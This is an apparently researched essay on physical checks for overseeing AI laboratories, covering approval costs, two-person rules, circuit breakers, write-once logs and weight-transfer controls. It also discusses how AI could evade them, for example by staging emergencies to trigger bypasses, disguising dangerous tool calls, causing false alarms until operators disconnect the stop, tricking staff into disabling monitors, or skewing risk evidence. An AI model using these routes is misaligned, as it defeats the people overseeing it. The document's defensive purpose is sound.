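When the machine holds a model, controlling what leaves it matters at least as much as controlling what enters. A thumb-sized drive can hold a terabyte of data, which would fill more than 300 million printed pages at 3,000 characters a page. If a laboratory lets only printed pages leave the room, people can still read the results, but stealing the model on paper would be very hard.

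The AI's answers are the hardest thing to control, because people run the AI to read and use them. A printed page can contain a program that somebody types into a connected computer, or an argument that persuades a reader to do something the AI can't do itself. An air gap forces the AI to go through someone inside the laboratory first, but it doesn't make the AI's arguments less convincing.

Staff can limit the AI's opportunities for persuasion by restricting the form of its answer. If its task is to say which of four designs will pass a test, the machine can print a single letter, which leaves almost no room to persuade anyone. This works only when people know the possible answers beforehand, so it is of little use for a new program or a research plan. Someone has to examine those before they leave the room.

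## What do physical checks cost, and how do they wear down?

Examining an AI's programs and plans by hand takes people's time, and whoever needs the result has to wait. The time spent and the delay both depend mostly on how many actions a laboratory requires a check for.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a laboratory's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day that need approval, and each approval takes 30 seconds. That is enough time to glance at a line of text and touch a token, but not to read a contract. The approvals would still take about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. Requiring a second approver for every action would double this to about 167 hours.

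Now suppose that only 20 actions a month need approval, and two people spend an hour on each. That comes to 40 person-hours a month, or about a quarter of one person's job. The quick reviews take more than twice that much time each day.

Checks also slow the agents down. An agent that takes two seconds per step finishes a 1,000-step task in 33 minutes. If it also waits 30 seconds for approval at every step, the task takes nearly nine hours. If only one step needs approval and the review takes an hour, the task takes 93 minutes.

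These figures assume that somebody is free whenever a request arrives. If requests arrive at random and one person handles them in turn, the average wait before she gets to a request is:

wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u))

Here s is the time each approval takes and u is the fraction of the day she is busy. With 30-second approvals, the average wait is 15 seconds if she is busy half the time, more than two minutes at 90%, and about 25 minutes at 99%. A laboratory that wants quick answers therefore has to pay approvers to be idle for part of the day. Agents can also multiply much faster than approvers, so people can't approve every step of work done at machine speed. They can approve a plan or a few important steps, and leave the rest to software.

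### Social Security's identity checks

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, tried to make many more people prove their identity in person. Callers had been able to claim benefits or change their bank details by answering questions about themselves. In March 2025, the agency announced that they would instead have to pass an online identity check or visit an office.

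An internal memo estimated that the new checks would send 75,000 to 85,000 more people to offices each week (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Proposed Trump policy could force thousands of citizens applying for Social Security*). Daily counts from the Social Security Administration (2026) show 658,627 visitors in the week of the memo, so the estimate implied an increase of 11% to 13%. The memo also predicted longer waits and "increased challenges for vulnerable populations". Offices had little capacity for extra visitors because the agency was cutting staff.

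The agency soon relaxed its requirements. On 26 March it exempted claims for disability benefits, Medicare and income support, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025). The Social Security Administration (2025) announced that from 14 April it would accept every kind of claim by phone and require an office visit only when software flagged something suspicious.

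Stricter checks remained for callers changing their bank details, who now had to log in to an online account, generate an eight-digit PIN and read it to the agent. The agency expected about half of them to fail, which would add nearly 2 million office visits a year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Nearly 2 Million More People Will Need to Visit Social Security Offices*. The think tank, which opposed the rule, found that 6 million older Americans lived more than a 45-mile trip from the nearest office.

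In July, the agency planned to extend the PIN to address changes, tax statements, benefit letters and questions about claims. It estimated that this would send 3.4 million people to offices, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security plans new restrictions for its phone line, citing fraud* (2025). Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025) reported that, after protests from groups representing older people, the agency said the PIN was optional and always had been. But Government Executive's *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* (2025) found that staff instructions still required the PIN for changes to bank details.

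By March 2026, the stricter checks applied only to those changes, according to the Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency expected 2.64 million people to be affected each year, and thought 2.08 million of them would give up on the PIN and use their online account, their bank or an office instead.

Keeping the check for bank details makes some sense, because changing them lets a thief collect someone else's payments. The case for checking every claim was much weaker. The agency's software screened more than 110,000 phone claims and rated only two as very likely to be fraudulent, Nextgov/FCW reported. A three-day hold for the screening delayed pensions, so the agency dropped it.

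Even for bank details, the benefit is uncertain. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities put misdirected payments at less than 0.01 percent of benefits. At the agency's average spending between 2015 and 2022, that is less than about $110 million a year, and most of the cases did not start with a phone call. The agency valued the time people would spend on the new process at $28.5 million a year, including waiting but not travel. At the same hourly rate, an hour of travel for each of a million people would add $23 million. The rule could therefore pay for itself only if it stopped a large share of the fraud that starts by phone. Past fraud is also a poor guide to what an AI could do with cloned voices and stolen answers.

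The Social Security Administration's counts don't show a surge in visitors. Its offices had about 2.38 million visitors in the four weeks to 27 February 2026, almost exactly as many as in the same weeks of 2025. But too much else had changed to isolate the effect of the identity rule. By then the agency was aiming to cut annual visits from more than 31 million to 15 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices* (2025).

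The surviving rule has two weaknesses that a laboratory should not copy. First, with a manager's approval, people in dire need who can't reach an office may answer the old security questions by phone. The agency concedes that this is less effective against fraud, and an impostor could claim to be in dire need. Second, someone who comes to the counter without an identity document can log in and show a PIN instead, so the evidence of who they are is still digital even though they are there in person.

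### How convenience removes a check

People also weaken checks on their own, often because the check keeps them somewhere they would rather leave. In 2026, a programmer wanted his coding agent to keep working on a laptop while he was out. He signed every change to his code with a key in the laptop's secure chip, which required his fingerprint each time, so no changes could be signed while he was forty miles away.

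By design, the signing software gave him no way to approve the laptop's requests remotely, so he made the laptop send them over the network to whichever device he was carrying. That device had its own key and signed only after a glance at its camera or a double press on his watch.

This preserved much of the check, because a person still had to act on a device he was holding and no key left its chip. But he no longer had to be with the machine where the agent was working. When he had no suitable connection, he could save changes unsigned and sign the whole batch later, one touch after another. The software could also keep an approval open for a while and sign everything during that time without asking him again.

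Those choices are reasonable for someone's own projects but would be dangerous at a laboratory that relied on the signature to show that a person had approved each change before a machine ran it. If the laboratory needs somebody in the room, the rule has to require that, because staff could otherwise provide the touch from elsewhere.

### Were the launch codes all zeros?

A well-known story about a safeguard weakened for convenience is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the US Air Force had kept the unlock code for its Minuteman nuclear missiles at 00000000 until 1977. In his account, commanders worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military denied this to Congress, writing that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never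 been used" to enable a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) replied with documents. According to a 1973 manual for crews, the code switches on their panel would normally be at 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning a separate switch to unlock the missiles, but none for entering a different code. In 1977, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, installed new panels that needed a code sent with the launch order. The command's own history for that year describes "removing the launch enable code" from the underground launch centres.

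The Air Force may have meant that switches left at zero didn't count as a code. But the command's history, as Blair quotes it, indicates that crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles before 1977. If so, the lock could not stop them from launching without permission, whatever digits it used.

*The secret code is 00000000*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, partly defends the all-zero code by arguing that the military designed such locks to stop other people from using captured weapons, not to restrain American launch officers. If so, the zeros are less surprising, but nobody should have counted the locks as protection against the crews.

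Blair also explains why the code changed. Crews had long broken the two-person rule by sleeping on duty, and the Air Force had ignored it. To save money, Strategic Air Command wanted to use fewer crews for more shifts, so it decided to let one person nap. It then needed a safeguard that would work with only one person awake, so it took the code out of the room. This was stronger than the two-person rule because it did not depend on anyone staying awake.

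### Getting locked out

A check that works well can also keep out people who urgently need to get in. On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet. Engineers could not reach the data centres over the main or backup network, and the failure had broken many of the tools they needed to find the cause, according to Facebook (2021). The company sent people to the sites, but the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to alter even from inside, so it "took extra time to activate the secure access protocols".

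Physical security caused problems for the engineers, but they "did not need to use a saw/grinder", according to a New York Times clarification described in HotHardware's *Was Facebook's Outage Really An Accident, A Hack Or Sabotage?* The clarification followed a rumour that they had cut their way in with an angle grinder.

The outage was a common-cause failure, because it took down both Facebook's services and the usual means of repairing them. A laboratory could create the same problem by installing door locks that depend on a server on the network they protect, or by keeping the combination to a safe in an online password manager. It can find such mistakes by disconnecting the network during a drill and checking whether staff can still get in.

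A more ordinary kind of lockout happens when key holders are absent. If two named approvers are each available 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time. If any two of five such approvers are enough, at least two are available 99.95% of the time. Both figures assume that absences are unrelated, but the pandemic kept the root key's officers at home at the same time. A jammed safe also delayed one of their ceremonies by four days, even though everyone was present.

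Tokens also go missing. If each of 20 approvers has a 2% chance of losing a token in a given year, the laboratory has a one in three chance of at least one loss that year. Keeping a spare in a safe prevents a loss from becoming an emergency.

Laboratories will be tempted to keep a way to bypass the check in an emergency, but an AI could stage an emergency to get staff to use it. It is safest to have no bypass for releasing a model's files, because a late release does little harm. Where a laboratory needs a bypass, it could seal the means of using it in an envelope, require two people to open the envelope, and investigate every opening.

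### Falling behind competitors

Suppose two laboratories run experiments that each take a day and depend on the previous result. One starts the next experiment immediately, while the other waits eight hours for approval each time. In a year, the first runs 365 experiments and the second runs 274. If the faster laboratory builds better models as a result, the slower one could lose customers, and with them its influence over how the industry behaves. Its managers would have a strong incentive to drop the approval step.

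Rare physical checks can cause long delays even if, as their defenders argue, they take little staff time. Forty hours of work a month is trivial for a company with hundreds of employees, but the wait for a one-hour review can be much longer than an hour. If both approvers work from nine to five on weekdays, a request made at a random time has a 76% chance of arriving when they are out. The wait for the office to open averages about 15 hours, counting requests made during working hours as no wait, and reaches 64 hours for a request made just after five on Friday.

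A laboratory can avoid most of this delay by keeping approvers on call or asking them early. Negotiating a contract to share a model with another company usually takes long enough for the head of security to schedule the release. Other work can continue while one request waits.

Incidents cause delays too. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days (264 hours) in 2026 because of an incident. If each physical approval stopped all work for an hour, 20 approvals a month would take 13 months to cause as much delay. Such approvals might not have prevented the incident, but the halt shows that developers can absorb far longer delays than rare checks would cause.

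Competition could make a check useless even if nobody abolishes it. Managers could exempt one action after another, with a plausible reason each time. Applying the same rule to all developers would reduce this pressure, but someone would have to verify that every developer followed it.

### How to tell when a check has become a formality

Several signs suggest that people are carrying out the checks without paying real attention. Most can also have an innocent explanation, so a laboratory should test before drawing conclusions.

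| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever refuses | Bad requests are rare | Submit a harmless test request that approvers should refuse |
| Approvals take less time than reading | The approver read the request beforehand | Ask afterwards what the request was for |
| Approvals arrive in batches | The approvers meet once a week | See whether any of the actions happened before the approvals |
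| Most requests use an exception | The rule covers too much | Have a tester with a false story ask for the exception |
| Tokens stay plugged in overnight | Somebody forgot once | Walk around the office unannounced |
| Staff instructions differ from the policy | The policy has just changed | Ask staff to demonstrate what they do |

A record with no refusals is weaker evidence of careless checking than it looks. If one request in 200 is bad, even a perfect approver has a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones among the next 200. Approval times can be better evidence. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read a 1,000-word order, so a long run of 20-second approvals suggests that the approver isn't reading the orders, unless she saw them earlier.

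Staff can detect a bypass by comparing the number of signed orders with the number of releases recorded by a machine the AI can't alter. If the approvers signed for 20 sets of files and 23 left the building, three releases bypassed the check.

The most direct test is to remove something the check is supposed to need and see whether the action still goes through. Before 1977, an inspector could have asked a missile crew in a simulator to unlock the missiles without any message from outside, and if Blair is right, the crew would have succeeded. A laboratory could ask one of its two key holders to stay home without telling other staff, then request the release of a dummy file. If the file is released anyway, somebody probably has a copy of the missing key or knows another route. Before closing that route, the laboratory should find out why staff needed it, because they will look for another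 if the check still gets in the way of their work.

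## Which steps in overseeing an AI should be anchored physically?

Staff have less reason to look for ways around physical checks when they rarely encounter them. A laboratory that wants staff to keep following these checks should therefore reserve them for a few steps and use software checks for the rest.

### A test for choosing

A step is a good candidate for a physical check if it meets five conditions:

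1. It is rare, so people can give each case real attention.
2. The harm it could cause is hard to undo.
3. The evidence of approval would otherwise be digital, so an AI could forge it.
4. The work can wait for the check.
5. No other route leads to the same effect.

Sending a model's files to another company easily meets the first four conditions. The fifth is seldom true at first, so the laboratory has to make it true by closing the other routes. An agent opening a file on a developer's computer fails the first and fourth, because agents do this thousands of times a day and would be useless if they had to wait.

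A rough calculation can support the judgement. A check is worth its cost if

n × c < r × p × L

The left side is the yearly cost of the checks, where n is the number of checks a year and c is the cost of each, including the delay. The right side is the average yearly loss they prevent, where r is the share of the harm that the checks would stop, p is the probability of the harm in a given year without them, and L is the loss if the harm happens.

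Two hypothetical cases show how much the answer can vary. The first is a transfer of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned and make up most of its files. The second is a routine tool call, a single action by an agent such as running a command.

| | Transfers of weights | Routine tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a year (n) | 20 | 3 million |
| Cost of each (c) | $2,000 | $1 |
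| Yearly cost (n × c) | $40,000 | $3 million |
| Share of harm stopped (r) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Yearly probability of harm (p) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Loss (L) | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Yearly loss prevented (r × p × L) | $500,000 | $2,000 |

Both conclusions would hold even if the guesses were far off. Checking transfers would still save more than it cost if the harm were only a twelfth as likely. Checking every tool call would lose money even if the harm were certain and the check always stopped it, because it would cost $3 million to save $1 million. An automated check that stopped harm equally well would save money overall only if it cost less than a fifteenth of a cent per call.

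Software could also pick out the riskiest calls for a person to check. If 500 of the 3 million calls carried half the risk, checking only those would cost $500 and prevent $1,000 of losses. But an AI could try to disguise a dangerous call so that the software doesn't pick it.

The share of harm stopped, r, is the hardest number to estimate. It falls as checks become more frequent, because people stop reading what they approve. It also depends on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. A check that stops half of all accidental releases might stop no deliberate ones if the AI knows another route. r should include only the harm that the physical check stops beyond existing controls. If a digital approval already stops 80% of bad transfers and the physical check stops half of the rest, r is 0.1. The check would then prevent $100,000 of losses a year, which is still more than it costs.

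When the possible loss is a catastrophe that kills millions of people, almost any check passes a cost-benefit test. The laboratory would learn more by ranking the proposed checks by loss prevented per dollar, because its approvers have limited attention however large the loss.

### Applying the test

Seven steps in overseeing an AI are plausible candidates for physical anchoring. All of them would otherwise rely on digital evidence or commands, so the table omits that condition and covers the other four. The frequencies are guesses for a large laboratory.

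| Step | How often? | Can people undo the harm? | Can it wait? | Other routes to the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling approvers and resetting their credentials | A few times a month | Only if they notice before the impostor acts | A day | Old recovery methods |
| Moving weights | 20 times a year | No | Days | Backups, and machines that run the model |
| Changing monitoring or permission rules | Weekly, for the important rules | Partly | Hours | Cutting off the monitor's data |
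| Starting a large training run or internal deployment | A few times a year | Partly | Days | Many smaller runs |
| Keeping logs | Constantly | No, if the only record is gone | No | Altering events before the log records them |
| Restarting after a shutdown | Rarely | Partly | Usually | Starting another copy |
| Cutting power | Almost never | Usually | No | None, if the model runs in one place |

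The enrolment of approvers should be anchored first, because every later check depends on it. It should happen in person, in front of somebody who knows the approver. This is most likely to fail when an approver is locked out while travelling and the help desk makes an exception. The laboratory should decide in advance that an approver who is locked out while travelling can't approve anything until she gets back.

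Before anyone moves weights, two approvers should each check separate evidence and sign the names of the model and the recipient as shown on a trusted display. The biggest weakness is that the rule may not cover every copy of the weights. RAND (2024), a study of protecting weights from theft that drew on interviews with 32 experts, warns that thieves can take a less secure copy even if the rest of the system is excellent.

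Limiting how fast data can leave the building helps with this problem because it covers many network routes at once. Anthropic had introduced a preliminary version by May 2025. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits were extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

An approved transfer can still lead to a leak. In January 2024, a model leaked after the French company Mistral had shared it with a few other companies. According to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, an employee of one of those companies leaked it. Two careful approvers could have correctly identified the recipient and still signed that transfer. Approvers should therefore also ask whether the recipient needs a copy or could work on the model at the laboratory.

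Engineers change monitoring software far too often for every edit to require a physical check. The laboratory can instead keep its most important rules in a short list on a separate server. The list would cover which actions need approval, who may approve them and which records the monitors receive. Tightening a rule could require one signature, and loosening a rule could require two. Each change, such as "Stop requiring approval for file releases", would be short enough to fit on a small screen.

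Anthropic's measures from 2025 cover more code but rely more on software. They require signatures on changes to the code that protects weights and security systems, and extra reviews for some changes. Anthropic also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That saves time, but people should review the short list themselves, because its purpose is to restrain models like Claude. Reviewers could still miss a change whose effect isn't obvious, such as renaming a log so that the monitor reads an empty file. After each change, somebody should try a harmless version of a forbidden action to see whether the alarm goes off.

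Large training runs and internal deployments are rare and expensive, so a day's wait for approval matters little. They can also be dangerous well before customers get access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that somebody could steal or misuse a model that only its developer is using, and that a capable enough model could escape during training. Approvers should question the model's testers face to face. Two approvers should then sign the order at the scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. The scheduler should run on a machine the AI can't administer.

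In practice, the model may start work before that meeting. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a goal under which one company officer "can (and usually will)" allow a temporary internal deployment before the alignment audit is complete. The company then had to finish the audit and seek another approval within a reasonable time. It retired the goal in October 2026 while it reconsidered its alignment goals. Early access helps staff learn about a model, but a later approval can't undo what the model has already done.

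A meeting held on time can still lead to a bad decision if the AI wrote the evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that once AI can automate research, it may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate it. A laboratory should have people rerun a few of the most important tests on machines the AI doesn't control.

People can't approve every log entry, because a computer may write thousands a second. But a machine can cheaply anchor the log physically by writing each entry to a disc that nobody can overwrite, or by sending it over a one-way link. A person then only has to collect the discs and compare them with the electronic record. If this arrangement fails, the most likely reason is that nobody made the comparison.

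Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour (Anthropic, 2026). Using AI makes sense because people couldn't read that much. But a laboratory that relies on one AI to report on another should also have people read a random sample from the discs, in case the AI doing the reporting leaves something out.

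### Why stopping should take one person and restarting several

Unlike moving weights, cutting power is urgent and usually reversible. A person should be able to open a circuit breaker by hand, since an AI could block a stop order sent over the network. The breaker also has to disconnect the backup batteries and generators, which would otherwise take over when the mains supply stops. The main weakness of cutting power is that another copy of the model may be running in a different building, so the laboratory needs a list of every site and someone at each one who can shut off the power.

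Suppose five people are on duty, and each has a 60% chance of recognising an emergency and acting on it. If any one of them can stop the AI, the chance that somebody does is 99%. If two have to act, it falls to 91%.

Restarting the AI should instead require several people to agree. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that the AI is safe to restart. If any one of them can restart it, there is a 41% chance that at least one would make this mistake. If three named people all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.1%. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real difference would be smaller, but requiring agreement would still reduce the risk.

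Both rules make it harder for an AI to keep itself running, because it has to deceive all five people on duty to prevent a stop and all three approvers to get a restart.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar imbalance between pausing and proceeding for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches humans in all areas. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Moving to the next stage of development would require a safety case, a structured argument that the stage is safe. A board with legal authority would approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model.

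The same proposal notes that before the United States set up a special system for urgent intelligence in 1959, critical reports took nine and a half hours to reach the White House. In the system's first year, the time fell to less than one hour. An AI could still do a lot of damage in an hour, so the person who notices a problem should be able to stop the AI without waiting for senior officials to reply.

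Companies' published promises to halt development cover slower decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that eight of twelve companies' policies called for halting development if a model developed dangerous capabilities before adequate safeguards were ready. Managers would normally decide this after tests, whereas an operator at a breaker may have a minute to act.

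These promises can also change. METR's count included an Anthropic policy that the company rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic now says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, though it remains free to pause. An operator's authority to stop a misbehaving model shouldn't depend on what a company decides about that broader commitment.

Before restarting an AI they have stopped, several people should meet in person, agree on what went wrong and check that the software about to run is the version they approved. Each should then turn a key or sign on a separate device. The greatest danger is that they accept a weak explanation because every hour offline costs money. They can resist this pressure better if the laboratory has already written down what evidence a restart requires. The AI itself shouldn't write the incident report.

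### Mistaken and malicious stops

When any one person can stop the AI, some stops will be mistakes. If each of the five people has a 1% chance of stopping the AI wrongly in a given year, the laboratory has about a 5% chance of at least one mistaken stop that year. Requiring two people to stop it would prevent almost all such mistakes.

Suppose, as in the weights example, that each year has a 0.1% chance of an emergency costing $1 billion. The one-person rule raises the chance of stopping it from 91% to 99%, which saves about $77,000 a year on average. If the yearly chance of a mistaken stop is 5%, the rule is worthwhile only if each mistake costs less than about $1.6 million. That limit would be higher if the emergency were more likely or the loss larger.

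The laboratory can stay within the limit by making stops less disruptive. Agents could save their work every few minutes, and important customers could switch automatically to an older model. One person could first disconnect the suspect model from its tools and the network, then cut its power if that didn't work. Shutting down a whole data centre that hospitals rely on is much more disruptive, so each model should have its own breaker where possible.

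Some stops would be deliberate sabotage. An angry employee might stop a training run to ruin it. An AI might cause false alarms until staff got tired of them and disconnected the button, or it might try to trick somebody into switching off the system that monitors it. The breaker should therefore cut power to the AI but leave the monitors and logs running. A camera on the breaker would discourage saboteurs, and a promise not to punish honest mistakes would encourage other staff to use it when they see a problem.

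A remote off switch is more dangerous than one on site, because one person could use it to shut down thousands of computers that belong to somebody else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how countries could check each other's compliance with AI rules. It recommends caution with any tool that can also enforce the rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. This advice is compatible with letting one operator stop a machine in the same building, since the operator can't use that power to shut down a rival country's data centres.

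### Existing and proposed measures that require a physical act

Anthropic's rule for access to weights began as a software approval. In July 2023, the company's *Frontier Model Security* recommended "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. It compared this to a vault that opens with two people's keys, but in the procedure it described, an employee would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason, which the two could do by clicking buttons.

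In October 2024, Anthropic planned to add a prompt from a hardware authentication device, and the plan is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The rule was in force by May 2025. Employees who need access to weights must now use a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party, and their access expires automatically. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections introduced then, although the details may change.

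This goes further than OpenAI's hardware-login rule for cybersecurity customers, because it covers each grant of access, not just the login. But Anthropic's description mentions a physical key only for the person making the request, so the second approval could be purely digital. An ordinary security key also has no trusted display to show users what they are approving.

Anthropic designed the rule mainly to stop thieves. Its 2025 list of attackers includes criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees, but not its own models. The list also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The company therefore did not claim that its security would stop the people who use the two-party procedure. In its newer roadmap, Anthropic treats AI systems as possible insiders, but so far mainly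 as a reason to improve records and monitoring.

RAND's study sets out five security levels for weights, and its physical requirements grow with the strength of the attacker. The top three are the most relevant:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main physical measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Guarded or locked data centres, searches for intruders and hidden devices | Two |
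| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | More guards, no personal devices nearby, hardware limits on data leaving, hardware-protected logs | Four |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, routine device inspections | Eight |

Level 3 also calls for several people to approve sensitive access, but RAND's summary doesn't mention any physical step they must take. The isolated network at level 5 is for weights that aren't serving customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought the measures in level 3 could stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, and some insisted on a few dozen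 at most.

RAND's security levels address theft, so they are an incomplete guide to controlling an AI. Guards at the door do not constrain a model that is already inside and has permission to use the network. Hardware limits on outgoing data and hardware-protected logs are more useful because they work the same way whether the attacker is a person or a program.

Anthropic now recommends security roughly equal to level 4 for the whole industry once models can automate the work of large research teams, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone. In October 2026, it reported that it had built a small prototype of how its work would run under extreme security, including air-gapped operation. The original plan included matching physical controls, but the company prioritized other work and focused on how much isolation would reduce productivity. It has since added the physical security of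 data centres to its goals, which it aims to meet by July 2027.

Volkov and colleagues propose secure rooms for outside auditors, modelled on the facilities where governments handle secrets. Auditors would hand over their phones at the door and work in a guarded room that blocks sound and radio signals. Inside, they could examine the weights directly, which many kinds of safety research require, but taking a copy away would be very hard. The proposal is an opinion piece and leaves the drawbacks to later work, including whether auditors would be 20% less productive or ten times less. It also suggests a cheaper alternative, a laptop with no ports, connected to the company's research system. This also slows down theft, but the auditor would see only what that system sends to the screen, so an AI that controlled the system could hide its own faults.

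### Proposals and laws that software approvals can satisfy

An off-switch built into a chip sounds like a physical check, but the approval it depends on is digital. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in every AI chip. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition, and works as follows:

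1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authority.
3. If the authority approves, it returns a licence, which is a digital signature on that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance drops by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working.

Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of a large AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie has not built such a chip. The design is mainly meant to stop a well-funded group from secretly using stolen or smuggled chips.

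The design helps with stopping an AI because the chips need regular approval to keep running. An AI that blocked every message would only make them stop sooner. But Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault doesn't shut everything down. An AI could therefore keep running for days after the authority stopped giving approval.

The authority's signing keys are the weak point. Anyone who stole them could approve anything, and if somebody destroyed every copy, the chips would become permanently useless. Petrie therefore recommends backups in several places, strong physical protection, and a quorum of independent parties for each use of the keys. A person has to act physically only if the authority adopts a rule that requires it, because otherwise a computer could sign licences without anyone watching.

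An AI that broke the signature scheme could write its own licences, and nobody could replace the public key, because it is part of the chip's wiring. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. One version stores 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. Each request names 50 of them, and a valid licence has to supply their values. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next request. That would take around 33 million tries, or about a year at one try per second. But the authority's computer has to store the secret bits for every chip, so an AI that got into that computer could read them instead of guessing.

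The pauses and board approvals in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal need not involve a physical act either. A board could meet by video and vote by email, and an AI might be able to forge both. A government project that adopted the plan could easily fix this by having the board meet in person for the few most important decisions.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires two-person verification, but only for systems that identify people from a distance by their face or another bodily feature. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

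The word "separately" usefully rules out a double check in which one person tells the other what to find. But the two people don't have to meet or use a device, so they could comply by each clicking a button. Under the original Act, this rule would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 December 2027, so organisations that use such systems should check which date is now in force.
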